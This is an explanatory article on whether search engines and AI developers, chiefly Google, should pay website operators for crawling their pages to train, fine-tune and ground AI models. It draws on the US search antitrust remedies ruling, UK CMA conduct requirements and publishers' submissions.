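# Compensation for website operators whose content is scraped to train search-linked AI models

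## How search engines and AI developers use crawled web pages

Search engines and AI developers copy web pages in bulk using crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically and save their contents. They use the copies to provide search results, train AI models and generate those models' answers. Whether the companies owe website operators anything for this is in dispute before courts, parliaments and competition authorities. The dispute is sharpest over Google, which trains AI on web pages and also runs the search engine that many of those sites depend on for readers.

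Crawled sites range from national newspapers to one-person hobby pages. In the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which sets rules for Google's use of search content in generative AI, "publisher" means everyone who makes content available on the web.

There are three broad views on payment. One is that AI companies owe nothing for training on pages anyone can open. Another is that they should ask first and pay a negotiated price. Others doubt that a small site can negotiate with Google at all, and want a law or a regulator to set the payment. Part of the disagreement arises because "using a page" can mean several technically different things.

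### The crawl and the search index

Before fetching a page, a compliant crawler checks the site's robots.txt, a text file in which the operator lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The file is a request and doesn't block anything by itself, so a company can ignore it and copy the page anyway.

Googlebot, the crawler behind Google Search, downloads web pages, and Google stores the copies in a repository named Docjoins. The best public description of Docjoins is in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta's September ruling on remedies in the US government's monopoly case over Google Search. According to an internal document quoted there, the main Docjoins corpus holds public web documents that Googlebot has visited at least once in the last few months. The public version omits the number of documents, but Google's staff described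 Common Crawl, a free web archive with a little over 3 billion documents in its latest release, as much smaller.

Google keeps ranking signals alongside each page's text. These are data that help it judge how relevant and trustworthy the page is. The search index is the organised copy from which Google draws its results. When someone searches for advice on apple trees, Google checks the index and shows the title of the gardener's page, a link to it and usually a short extract. The gardener can take the page out of the index using tools Google offers.

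### Pre-training

Google can also use the stored copy to train AI models. It draws on Docjoins for a dataset it calls the Google Common Corpus, which it uses to pre-train its Gemini models.

Pre-training starts with a model whose parameters, its internal numbers, encode nothing useful yet. The developer splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and runs the model on the text to get a probability for each possible next token. Software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For example, if a gardener's web page contains "prune in late winter", the adjustment makes "winter" slightly more probable after "prune in late". Repeating these adjustments over an enormous amount of text produces a model that can write fluently and answer many questions.

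Developers discard most crawled text before training, filtering out duplicates, spam and weak writing. Gregory Durrett, the plaintiffs' expert on language models, described one open dataset whose makers kept 0.14% of the Common Crawl material they started with. An operator who finds an AI crawler in the site's logs therefore knows that someone copied the pages, but not whether any model was trained on them. A page's content can also be used in training more than once. In its proposed findings of fact, the US Department of Justice (2025) described a Google dataset named Aquarium, which consists of questions and answers derived from web documents in the index. Google trains its base Gemini models on both Aquarium and the pages themselves.

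The model keeps a set of adjusted numbers, with no file labelled as the gardener's page. It cannot store information in what the US District Court for the District of Columbia called a "lossless way". Models are fairly accurate on facts that appear often in their training data and less reliable on obscure ones. The standard advice on apple trees, which thousands of sites repeat, will probably survive training, but the gardener's own observation about one local variety may well be lost. This complicates pricing a single site, because the material that survives best is often material that many other sites also supplied.

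Google can delete a page from its training dataset before the next training run, and it already filters out pages whose operators have opted out. But Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content it had already added to its models. The CMA wrote this limit into its guidance, so the control it requires applies only to content that has not yet been added to a model. Retraining takes weeks or months, and an opt-out changes nothing for users until a new model replaces the old one.

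Users of a purely pre-trained model see no sources. The links that a chatbot shows under factual answers come from a search engine, which the chatbot queries when the user asks a question.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular job, such as answering questions. The developer picks the data for this purpose.

AI Overviews, the summaries that Google introduced in 2024 at the top of its results page, run on a family of models named MAGIT. According to the US Department of Justice, Google makes these models by fine-tuning a base Gemini model on users' queries and the results for them. A website operator's page might be among those results. Like pre-training, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the operator cannot remove the page's influence and the searcher cannot see it.

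Google argued to the CMA that fine-tuning has nothing to do with publishers' complaint about lost visits. Publishers, including the Financial Times and the Guardian's owner, replied that if they stopped Google from retrieving their pages for answers, Google could use fine-tuning instead. The CMA agreed that this risk was real and counted fine-tuning as training. The court's account of how models store information suggests that a fine-tuned model could answer questions about common knowledge without the page, but would be a poor replacement for it on this morning's news or the gardener's local apple variety.

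### Grounding

A model that relies on its parameters alone produces plausible falsehoods and has no information from after its training data ends. The court gave the example of a model with data up to October 2024, which could not answer a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Such models can also do poorly on older facts. Durrett cited one that, without a search tool, correctly answered only 38.2% of questions whose answers were easy to find on Wikipedia.

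Grounding is the usual remedy. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024), which the company sent to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, defines it as "the ability to connect a generative AI model's output to sources of information". It works in four steps:

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine looks these up in its index and returns the pages that rank highest.
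3. The system puts text from those pages in front of the model, together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer from that material, often with links to the pages.

For its Gemini models, Google uses a simplified search system named FastSearch. It retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Google Search, which makes it faster but lowers the quality of its results. AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, runs several related searches at once and combines the results, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). A question about an old orchard might lead to separate searches on pruning, disease and local climate, and a gardener's page could turn up in any of them.

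Grounding does not change the model's parameters. The model uses the page's text for one answer, and afterwards only the copy in the index remains. Withdrawal is therefore far more effective here than with training, because once the gardener removes the page from the pool that Google retrieves from, later answers cannot draw on it. The user also has a good chance of seeing the source. In testimony that the US Department of Justice put before the court, Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said that the Gemini app will "often" add links to the pages that Search returned. Some answers may still lack links, and users may not click the links they see.

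Google also sells grounding to others. Customers of its cloud service Vertex AI can ground their own models in Google Search results, and Google has supplied Meta with a search connection for the same purpose. A page that Googlebot fetched for the search engine can therefore support an answer in another company's product.

This trade prompted Google's letter to the Lords committee. The Financial Times had told the committee that a publisher could keep its work out of grounding only by leaving Google Search altogether. Google called that inaccurate. A site that sets Google-Extended, an entry in robots.txt for refusing some AI uses, stays out of grounding for the Gemini app and Vertex AI and keeps its place in search. That answers the newspaper's claim for those two products. Google's response on AI Overviews is less reassuring, because it pointed publishers to its general search controls,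 which also shorten or remove the text that Google may show from a page in other search features.

### Why the uses call for different payments

AI developers train a model on crawled pages before anyone asks it a question. Training mixes each page with a vast number of others, and nobody can reverse it. A training fee has to cover years of future use that neither side can measure when they make the deal, and the website operator has little leverage left over that model once training ends. A lump sum for access to an archive suits these conditions, perhaps with a new payment for each new model.

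Grounding retrieves web pages anew for each question. The search system returns a list of addresses each time, so the company can count how often it used a site operator's page, which makes paying per use at least technically possible. The operator can also withdraw the page if the price is too low. Payment per use would come closer to compensating for a loss, because the answer goes to a person who might otherwise have visited the site. However, AI Mode may retrieve many pages for one question, and a simple count treats a page that confirmed a date the same as one that supplied most of the answer.

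Showing an extract in ordinary search results is the oldest of these uses and the easiest to observe, since anyone can see which words the search engine took. The extract appears beside a link that readers must follow to see more. A claim for payment for this use depends on how far the extract satisfies readers by itself. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives press publishers a right to refuse certain online uses or ask for a fee. In response to the CMA's consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined that right in practice.

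Google objects to treating training and grounding separately. It warned the CMA of "free-riding" by publishers, who could accept grounding, which brings them visitors, but refuse the training that the AI product needs to exist. This argument has some merit when links in AI answers bring a site substantial traffic, because the site is then already getting a return from a product that training made possible. The argument is weaker for sites that get less of this traffic, and it does not apply to sites that AI answers hardly ever link to.

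### Crawling in exchange for visitors

For most of the web's history, websites did not charge search engines for ordinary crawling. Operators let Google's crawler, Googlebot, access their pages, and Google used the material to run a search engine and sold advertising beside the results. In return, operators got visitors, who might see adverts, take out a subscription or just read the page.

No contract set out these terms, but Google's staff understood them. The US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes an internal document in which they attributed the size of the Google Common Corpus, a training set, partly to "the willingness of content publishers to have their content crawled by Googlebot" in order to appear in search.

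Corint Media, a German company that manages press publishers' rights, and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web told the CMA that publishers had consented to crawling only so that Google could display and link to their pages. This is a convincing description of what operators expected, but a weaker claim about consent, because most operators never stated any purpose. Robots.txt in its traditional form let them specify which crawlers could access which pages, but not that the access was for search only.

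On a traditional results page, users have to click through to a website to answer most questions. An AI Overview can answer them on Google's own page. For a question about pruning, it can give the month, the tools and the angle of the cut, with a gardener's site as one link among several. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that people visit publishers' sites less often when they receive a narrative summary instead of a list of links, and that publishers lose revenue as a result. The evidence for this finding was thin. The court cited a brief from the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade association, for the lost revenue, and it heard no testimony from publishers.

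Google describes the effect differently, reporting that people with AI Overviews visit a wider variety of sites and that those who click are more likely to spend more time on the page they reach. According to another Google document in the court record, a page linked in an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would have as an ordinary result for the same query. These claims are compatible with publishers' complaints, because the few pages an overview links to can gain clicks while the other results lose more. Only measurements of actual visits can show the net effect.

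With training, the old exchange has even less to offer the operator. A model that answers from its parameters sends nobody anywhere.

### One crawler, several uses

An AI developer without a search engine has to run its own crawler or use an archive such as Common Crawl. A website operator can block that crawler without changing the site's position in Google's results, so the operator loses very little and can wait for an offer of payment.

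The boundary between AI developers and search companies has been blurring. In 2024, OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results. Google declined, and OpenAI has been building its own index after quality problems with other suppliers. Microsoft has long had both a search engine, Bing, and AI products that draw on it. A site that refuses to let a search company use its content risks only the traffic that company's search engine sends it. Microsoft had 30% of desktop search and about 1% of mobile search, according to figures the US Department of Justice gave the court in 2025. Many sites could survive without traffic from Bing, far more than could survive without traffic from Google.

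Google uses the same crawler to fetch pages for its search index and its AI. A site that blocks Googlebot to keep its pages out of AI Overviews therefore risks disappearing from Google's search results too. Judge Amit Mehta, who presided over the Google search antitrust case, described publishers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Google-Extended gives them only a partial opt-out, and testimony at the case's remedies trial showed its limits.

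Publishers' opt-out from AI training applied to DeepMind but not to Google's search division. On 2 May 2025, Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Department of Justice, asked Collins whether the search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on the opted-out data. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied, as reported in Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*.

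Aguilar then produced an internal planning draft from August 2024, *Search GenAI <> Gemini v3*, signed with staff user names (ranka, stbaker and colleagues, 2024). It proposed a small Gemini model built for Search. One advantage it listed was that the team could restore data that Google had filtered out of the Google Common Corpus because of Google-Extended. The draft estimated that this filter had removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens. Mehta asked whether that meant publishers' opt-outs had removed 50%, and Collins confirmed it.

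The safe reading of the exhibit is that opt-outs removed half of one part of Google's training data, though press reports took the figure to mean half of all of it. The share of the whole that opt-outs removed is unknown. In the exhibit, ranka and colleagues introduced the estimate with the words "Just for" and the name of a subset. The machine-readable text of the public copy gives that name as "Indies", most likely a misreading of "Indics", meaning Indian languages. The size of the figure also points to a subset. Spread over a corpus larger than Common Crawl's 3 billion documents, 160 billion tokens would average about 50 per document at most, or roughly two sentences, unless Google had already discarded most of the pages.

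The draft, which was only a proposal, also listed other material that a model built for Search could train on: records of users' search sessions, anonymised queries from NavBoost (a ranking system that relies on users' clicks) and YouTube videos. Collins's answer established that the search division was free to train on opted-out pages, but not how much of their text it used. The US Department of Justice asserted that Google Search trains and fine-tunes its models on such pages, but it was a party to the case. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that publishers could not opt out of the fine-tuning of Google's search models. It ordered no remedy for them because the case concerned Google's contracts with phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers, not its treatment of websites.

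## The case that training on open web pages requires no payment

Google has argued that it owes website operators nothing for training on pages that anyone can open. Roxanne Carter, who leads the company's policy work on copyright, defended this view before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in January 2026. When the chair asked whether rightsholders should be paid for AI systems' use of their works, Carter answered, "If that content is freely available on the web, then no" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). She argued that a model analyses huge amounts of text for statistical relationships between words, does not store the text like a database, and is not designed to copy it. Google (2025) had already written in its response to the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI that "training on the open web must be free".

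Google accepts that website operators may refuse to let their content be used for AI training. It asked the government for a text and data mining exception, a copyright rule that allows automated copying for analysis, with an opt-out for rightsholders. But it told the government that a right to prohibit or authorise a use "does not extend to a right to be paid". On this view, an operator who dislikes AI training can withhold the site, and Google can train its models without it.

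That position is more moderate than "must be free" suggests, provided that refusal works. For search models it often didn't work, because Google's search division was free to train on pages whose operators had opted out. An opt-out also puts the work on the operator, as the content consultant Steve Wilson-Beales complained to Brooker (2026) in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*. An operator who has never heard of Google-Extended is in practice letting Google use the pages for free.

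### What Google does pay for

Carter said that Google needs no licence to train but does pay for access to material such as archives, specialised datasets, content kept off the open web and content whose owners have opted out. Google says that it trains its models primarily on public, crawlable web data, so by Carter's account it does not pay for most of what it uses.

Google held the same position in June 2026. Its policy paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* likens training on public web data to "an art student taking inspiration from walking through a gallery". It calls such training a "transformative, non-expressive use" that US fair use and foreign copyright exceptions should continue to protect. The paid deals it describes are for "specialized, non-public content". In a statement that month, *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Google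 vice-president Markham Erickson listed fees for displaying news and a pilot scheme for websites that improve grounded answers, but no fee for training on open pages.

Whether Google pays for text depends on whether it can already access it, regardless of how much the text is worth to the model. The same article can be free on an open page and cost money in a private archive. Few companies pay for what they can take for free, but that doesn't show that Google owes website operators nothing.

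Anyone can still read opted-out pages, but Carter put them in the paid category, so opting out may give an operator something to sell. In 2025 Google rejected "the framing of rights reservation as a licensing mechanism". It was more receptive to the idea in its 2026 paper, writing that opt-out controls "enable markets to work and allocate value where appropriate".

Google may also be seeking permission that it says it doesn't need. PYMNTS's *Google Tells Publishers to Share Content for AI or Lose Fees* (2026) relayed a report that Google was asking news publishers in a paid pilot for broad rights over their content, possibly including the right to use it for AI training. According to the report, which relied on one unnamed source, publishers who stayed out would eventually lose the annual fee they receive for appearing in Google News. Even if the report is accurate, the request would not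 be an admission that the law requires a contract, since a company facing lawsuits may want one as insurance.

### Learning from a page without republishing it

Copyright covers an author's wording but not the facts, so someone who reads a gardening site and then advises a neighbour on pruning owes the site's author nothing. Google argues that models learn "in much the same way as people do". Developers make temporary copies of pages during training, but nobody reads those copies for their prose.

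Carter added that a bigger and more varied collection of training text makes copying less likely. A model trained only on the phrase "peanut butter" would learn that "butter" follows "peanut", but not that "allergy" can too.

Researchers can test how often models repeat their training material. Google's 2025 response cited a 2023 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who tried to extract training pictures from an image generator and got 94 near-duplicates in 175 million attempts. That rate makes copying look rarer than it does when counted per picture. The researchers made 500 attempts on each of 350,000 pictures, so the success rate per picture was up to about one in 3,700. They had also picked the pictures that appeared most often in the training set, which makes success more likely than for a typical picture. Because the study tested images, it is poor evidence about how a current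 language model treats a news article.

Carter told the Lords that early models had carried a risk of replication, but she did not think it remained. She went further than Google had in its written response, which described replication as rare but still possible. Guy Gadney, who runs the small British AI studio Charismatic.ai and gave evidence beside her, said AI systems had certainly produced infringing outputs, though he thought filters could stop them.

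In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court said that Gemini may violate publishers' copyright when it reproduces recognisable portions of their articles, according to Slashdot's repost of a Reuters story, *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026). This is a problem for the claim that AI products never republish pages, but less so for the narrower claim about training, because a grounded model can reproduce an article it has just retrieved without having trained on it.

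A model can also draw readers away from a site without repeating any of its sentences. Google wants the legal test to be whether a particular output copies an earlier text. A newly worded answer about pruning passes that test, but the searcher still has no reason to visit the gardener's site. One publishing executive told Digiday's *The Rundown* that Google was drawing a "false distinction" between training and outputs, since it profits from the journalism whether or not the answer credits anyone. Better data on memorisation won't resolve this part of the dispute, which is over whether a company that copies most of the public web and sells the result should have the same freedom people have to learn from what they read.

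### How much one site adds

Google's second argument, made to the UK government, is that a model can do without any one item and that "the value comes from the total collection". If the gardener's site were removed from the training set, the model would almost certainly answer questions about apple trees just as well.

The content of one small site very plausibly has no unique value for training, and developers could check this by training models with and without the site. Google also said that no type of content has unique value, naming news, blogs, recipes and reviews. That is much harder to believe, because a model trained without any news would probably know a good deal less about recent events.

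Google's purchases also suggest that some content matters more than the rest. Carter said that the company had made deals, including one with the publisher Bloomsbury, because it wanted specific UK content in its training data. Google's *A practical approach to creative content and AI training* says that AI developers are "increasingly learning how to assess the usefulness of individual content". This is hard to reconcile with Google's 2025 claim that "no single piece of content has value". The internal draft from August 2024 also listed the return of opted-out text as an advantage of building a separate model for Search.

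The larger difficulty is in applying the argument about one site to all of them. Google can tell each operator that the model would be fine without their site, and may be right each time, yet end up with a collection it describes as essential without having paid any of the operators who supplied it.

A working paper from Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, makes the argument more carefully, and Google quoted the paper in 2025. Economists often say that each input to production should be paid its marginal contribution, meaning the extra output that a little more of it brings. By Euler's theorem, these payments add up to exactly the value of the output if doubling every input doubles the output. Bruegel argues that this rule fails for training data because doubling the data does not double what a model can do, and because data, unlike steel or labour, can serve any number of users at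 once.

The right payment may still be more than zero. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling of the training text raised a model's value by 10%. Value would then be roughly proportional to the amount of text raised to the power of 0.14, and paying for all the text at its marginal contribution would cost about 14% of the model's value. Any positive figure in place of the 10% also gives a positive payment. Google concluded from the Bruegel paper that pricing "becomes a pure bargaining issue". That may well be correct, but most websites have less bargaining power than Google.

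### The cost of licensing the web

Training a large model takes billions of pieces of data, and Google says that payment at that scale becomes "prohibitively complex". Copyright doesn't have to be registered, so a crawler can't determine who owns a text, whether the owner has already licensed it or whether it is out of copyright. If finding an owner, agreeing terms and sending the money cost £20, and the licence was worth £2, the two sides together would be better off without the deal.

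I expect this argument is the hardest to answer in the case of small sites, but it depends on the cost of a licence and its value, and Google gave the government neither figure.

Gadney's experience shows how slow and expensive ordinary licensing can be. In the mid-1990s, when he worked for Penguin Books, a rightsholder quoted about £250,000 for ten 30-second music clips, and Penguin went without them. More recently, his company needed over a year to license John Wyndham's novel *The Kraken Wakes* for a video game. But those were individual negotiations over commercially valuable works, and nobody proposes to license millions of hobby sites that way. Gadney himself thinks that anyone who uses copyright material commercially should pay for it.

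Standard terms and pooled rights would reduce the cost of licensing. In 2025, Google said that licensing through collecting societies, which manage many owners' rights together, would be "extremely challenging and disproportionate". A year later, however, Carter told the Lords that although pricing every item on the internet would be a challenge, a voluntary exchange pooling smaller creators "could be very useful".

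Google has also long paid websites through its advertising tools, which share revenue with the sites that show the adverts. Google says that news publishers keep between 70% and 95% of that revenue. Unlike an advert, a page in a training set has no known price, so the hard part is deciding how much each site should get. A flat rate would avoid most of that work, though it would overpay some sites and underpay others.

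### Small developers, archives and research

A payment rule meant to restrain Google could protect it from competitors, because Google could easily pay a licence bill that might put a start-up out of business. Google warned the government that start-ups would struggle even to work out a sensible price. If publishers sold training rights for large lump sums, the richest developers would buy them and everyone else would train on what was left.

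The Allen Institute in the US apparently spent just $90 million on its language model Olmo 3 and is open about the data it used, according to Viscount Colville, a member of the Lords committee. A fixed licence fee would be a far greater burden on a project of that size than on Google. Licences could also make it harder for developers to be open about their data, because permission to train on a text may not include permission to publish it in a dataset.

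A fee's effect on competition depends heavily on how it is structured. A share of revenue, or an exemption for companies below a certain size, would deter far fewer newcomers than a lump sum. Free training also favours Google, because most sites can't realistically block its crawler. The chair of the Communications and Digital Committee told Carter that earlier witnesses had blamed Google for holding up a fair market, arguing that nobody else will pay if Google doesn't.

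In a related argument, Katie O'Donovan, Google's head of public policy in the UK, said that companies wanting to train a model "have to go to a different jurisdiction", as quoted in Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026). The argument holds only while other countries allow unlicensed training, and dozens of US lawsuits now depend on whether fair use covers it. The Lords committee was unpersuaded and urged the government to reject a broad commercial exception and create the conditions for a licensing market, according to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026).

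The open-web objection is that a payment rule would also affect people who don't sell AI. Archives and researchers copy pages much as AI developers do, and Common Crawl can give its archive away because it doesn't pay for each page. A law that charged for every copy would apply to an archive with no income as well as to Google. Lawmakers can avoid this with an exemption. The UK already has one for non-commercial research, and Google asked the government to keep it. That exemption would not cover a start-up that trained a commercial model on Common Crawl.

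An exemption wouldn't help if operators restricted access to their sites while waiting for an offer. A newspaper that blocks every unfamiliar crawler, or moves its articles behind a login, shuts out historians along with AI companies. But not paying operators can have the same result, because a site that gets neither visitors nor fees has little reason to stay open. Researchers could test which effect is larger by comparing how many sites block archive crawlers before and after payment becomes available.

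### Visitors and free-riding

Google also argues that websites already get traffic in return. Erickson wrote that Google's products, including its AI features in Search, drive "billions of clicks to websites every day". In its submission to the CMA, Google disagreed with claims that recent innovations in Search had harmed publishers.

Billions of clicks a day is a lot of traffic, but the figure doesn't show whether traffic is rising or falling, or separate clicks on AI answers from clicks on ordinary results. Google could publish both. Sites also received search traffic before Google trained language models on their pages, so that traffic can count as payment for training only if training brings visits they would not otherwise have had. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the CMA that Google used its power in search to force publishers to provide "valuable content for free".

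Google raised a free-riding objection with the CMA that is based on the same traffic. It argued that, outside Search, sites that accepted grounding but refused training would benefit from training data that only other sites had supplied.

This would be a problem if many sites did it. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Google's claim that no single site matters to training, because one site's refusal would then barely affect Google. It works only if refusals add up, in which case contributions add up too, as publishers say when they ask for payment. Guardian Media Group told the CMA that each use of its content replaces visits to a different degree and so has a different value. On that reasoning, a publisher that sells grounding but withholds training is declining one of two deals.

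The CMA declined to make Google split Google-Extended into separate controls for training and grounding, but for a different reason. It had seen no evidence that the split was needed to address its concerns, which were about Google's advantage from search and publishers' uncertainty over how the control works. It took the same view of separate controls within Search, where it also worried about complexity, but it added training to the uses that Google must let sites refuse there. Google told the CMA that it could feasibly exclude pages withheld through Google-Extended from later fine-tuning of the models that write its AI search answers. If it does so, a site could refuse training and still appear in AI Overviews, which is close to the behaviour Google warned about. Google could then measure how many sites do this and whether its search models get worse as a result.

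## The case for consent first and a negotiated price

Most of the news and professional publishers that responded to the CMA want AI companies to get a site's agreement before using its pages, and to negotiate the price. An operator wouldn't have to prove that a page improved a model or that an AI answer reduced visits to the site. If the two sides couldn't agree on a price, the AI company couldn't use the pages.

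The UK press regulator Impress and four associations of online, independent and local publishers wrote in their *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation* that "Publishers own their content and those using it must ask permission". The courts are still deciding how far copyright lets publishers require permission for AI training, so much of what publishers told the CMA was about how Google obtained their pages.

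### Permission for search only

Most operators never told search engines how their pages could be used, but the Guardian says it did. According to Guardian Media Group's *GMG response*, its terms of service offer articles to private, non-commercial readers, it has let crawlers in only to list those articles in ordinary search results, and any other use needs a commercial licence. The Guardian has no paywall, but its owner argued that "publicly available" does not mean free to use.

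Similarly, anyone can watch a free television channel, but a rival can't rebroadcast its programmes without a licence. Google would reply that training is closer to watching than to rebroadcasting. The comparison fits grounding better, because grounding may show users parts of the page's text.

The News Media Association, which represents about 900 UK news titles, argued that publishers' consent to crawling was "compelled" because they can't reach readers through search unless they admit Googlebot. The academic group Shaping Competition in the Digital Age considered this description well-founded.

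Publishers can argue that they gave permission only for search, so no AI company ever had permission for anything else. They can also argue that their permission was compelled, in which case even a general permission would carry little weight. The second argument works only against a company that a site can't realistically block, which means Google and hardly anyone else. A publisher that wants payment from an AI developer with no search engine needs the first argument, or copyright.

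A newspaper may not be free to allow AI use of everything on its site. The News Media Association said that many publishers' contracts with freelancers and agencies restrict reuse beyond normal online publication, so blanket permission could breach them. The association was arguing for more precise controls, but the same contracts would make it harder for an AI company to license a whole site's content in one deal.

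### Who has to act

Under an opt-out, Google can treat silence as consent. In *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*, DMG Media asked that Google instead leave every site out of its AI services until the operator agreed, for example through a consent banner in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website operators. DMG Media compared this with data protection law, which requires publishers to seek consent from their own users. The Professional Publishers Association (PPA) also suggested a banner and said that a passive opt-out was neither adequate nor fair given Google's power.

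Google knows what its AI products do and earns money from them, but under an opt-out, a gardener with a small site has to find out that a control exists, work out what it covers, set it correctly and check again when Google launches something new. This work may only put the site back in the position it would have had if Google had never used it. Movement for an Open Web seems right to call this a shift of the burden from Google to copyright holders.

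The default also applies to every operator who does nothing. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 gardening sites change the setting. Under an opt-out, Google can use the other 900 without paying. Under an opt-in, it can use only the 100 and must offer the rest a reason to join. DMG Media expected an opt-in to strengthen publishers' bargaining position.

The comparison with data protection also suggests a weakness in opt-in consent. Many people click whatever makes a cookie banner go away, and a gardener who runs a website might do the same in Search Console, particularly if the banner promised more visibility. With an opt-in, Google gets an explicit answer from each operator, but operators can still consent without being paid.

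Another objection came from the International Centre for Law and Economics, which told the CMA that Google would need publishers' consent for grounding while other AI developers had to follow only general copyright law. DMG Media's submission partly answers this by stating that most other AI companies already have separate AI crawlers that sites can block. The CMA kept the opt-out despite the objection.

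### Value taken without a link

Publishers don't accept that a link is enough compensation, partly because some uses of their content never produce one. DMG Media asked Google to disclose "zero-impression" grounding, in which a page helps produce an answer but the user never sees it named. The publisher gets no visit or credit, and can't tell from its own logs that its page was used.

Fine-tuning uses publishers' content without ever showing a source. DMG Media argued that fine-tuning extracts "durable editorial value", because repeated testing and user feedback can teach a model the writing styles, news judgement and formats that readers trust. The company compared the process to editorial focus groups and added that it helps a model choose better pages for grounding later, so a publisher's work could improve answers that cite someone else.

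This is plausible, but DMG Media gave no measurement of how much an AI Overview draws on newspapers and how much on Google's own testing. Copyright also doesn't normally protect a style or a sense of which fact should come first. The argument supports a right to bargain over access better than it supports a claim that Google copied something.

The News Media Association thinks fine-tuning on publishers' content is probably worth far more than pre-training on it, because models gain most from specialised, high-quality and recent material. The European Publishers Council called fine-tuning "a form of creeping value-extraction". Both groups fear that fine-tuning could replace grounding, which would leave publishers with less to sell. That risk is probably greater for reviews and explainers that stay useful for months than for breaking news.

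### Paying for the next article

In February 2026 the heads of five UK news organisations wrote an open letter to launch a coalition called SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights). They said that AI companies had scraped and reused their material without common standards for permission or payment, "weakening the economic model that supports journalism", as quoted in Manx Radio's *Sky News forms consortium to drive push for AI standards*. DMG Media said that if publishers can't earn a return on expensive reporting, they could turn to cheaper material, leaving AI companies with worse pages to draw on.

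AI companies would also suffer if publishers cut back on reporting, but each has less reason to pay voluntarily because it benefits from good reporting no matter who funds it. If Google paid a local newspaper enough to keep its court reporter, a competitor could use the same reports without contributing. A consent requirement would make each company pay for its own access, although a competitor could still get the facts from another site that had rewritten them.

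The incentive argument is strongest for work that is expensive to produce and quickly goes out of date. It is weaker for the gardener, who may enjoy writing about apple trees and continue without payment. Paying for an article from 2015 can't affect whether it was written, though the prospect of income from an archive might encourage a publisher to commission more articles now.

### Separate choices and bargaining power

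When one switch controls several uses of a site's content, an AI company can get one of those uses free. Suppose that appearing in Google's AI answers brings a magazine £100 a month from extra visits, and that the magazine wouldn't accept less than £60 a month for training on its articles. With one switch for both uses, the magazine is £40 better off leaving it on, and Google pays nothing for the training. With two switches, the magazine can allow its articles to appear in AI answers and refuse training until Google offers at least £60 a month.

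The second switch lets the magazine withhold its articles from training, but doesn't make Google want them. If the articles add only £5 a month to the value of Google's models, there will be no deal. The magazine will have kept its work out of training, which it may value in itself, but it won't have earned anything.

The News Media Association wanted separate controls partly so that publishers and Google could agree a price for grounding answers in Gemini and leave the argument over training for later. It suspects that Google resists paying for training because one payment would set a precedent for the rest of the web. Publishers asked for a third control because they feared that fine-tuning would replace grounding.

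DMG Media and others also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. A publisher may feel unable to leave AI Overviews, which sit at the top of the results page, and a shared control would then force it to stay in AI Mode as well. The European Publishers Council said that AI Mode users are less likely to visit the source. Google told the CMA that the two features increasingly work as one experience.

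Letting website operators choose page by page matters because a threat to withdraw a whole site is rarely believable. A newspaper that depends on search could hold back its investigations but leave its weather page available. The European Publishers Council wanted to go further and hold back stories while they were new, when they are worth most.

Sellers also need to know what the buyer used. In June 2026 SPUR published a draft "common language" for AI companies to report their use of publishers' content (Tobitt, 2026, *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content*). Publishers could write it into licensing deals. Without such reports, a publisher negotiating with Google has to rely on Google's account of how useful the publisher's pages are.

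The CMA accepted page-by-page choices but worried that more controls would be too complicated, which is a reasonable concern for small sites. Guardian Media Group wanted separate permissions for search, training, fine-tuning, grounding and every other named AI feature. A national newspaper can assign staff to manage those permissions across thousands of pages, but a gardener with a small site would probably set them once and never look at them again.

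### Divisions among publishers

The Guardian wanted an opt-in for each service. The News Media Association, whose members include the Guardian, was willing to work with an opt-out if the CMA enforced it. The association asked for a "Publisher Choice Tool" in Search Console and repeated reminders, so that small publishers would know they had a choice. News Media Europe (2026) also backed the CMA's approach in principle and concentrated on audits, loopholes and tougher measures if Google didn't comply. Some of this difference may be tactical, since the CMA had already proposed an opt-out. Even the News Media Association wanted Google to get permission before selling scraped content to other companies.

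Publishers also disagree about what they want in return. DMG Media wants a market where it can price each use. The European Publishers Council warned that even large licensing payments could not make up for lost reach, weaker brands and the loss of direct contact with readers. Impress and its co-signatories asked for "options not withdrawal", so that publishers could stay in AI search but choose how their work appeared, perhaps with full citations or prominent links. They also wanted AI features to send readers to publishers' sites.

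Some website operators want their content removed from AI models. Impress asked for a right to have content removed from models that Google had already trained, and said it did not believe Google's claim that this was impossible. If the CMA accepted the claim, Impress wanted it to move faster on compensation. Payment would then be a substitute for removal, which publishers would have preferred. A consent rule serves both the operator who wants £60 and the one who would refuse £6,000, whereas a scheme that guaranteed payment but gave no right to refuse would serve only the first.

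Size divides publishers more deeply. Movement for an Open Web told the CMA that existing AI deals are largely secret and leave out small businesses. Impress feared that only the largest publishing groups would survive further delay, and said some of the publishers it spoke for got up to 90% of their traffic from search. A publisher that dependent on search can hardly refuse Google's terms, even if Google agrees to negotiate.

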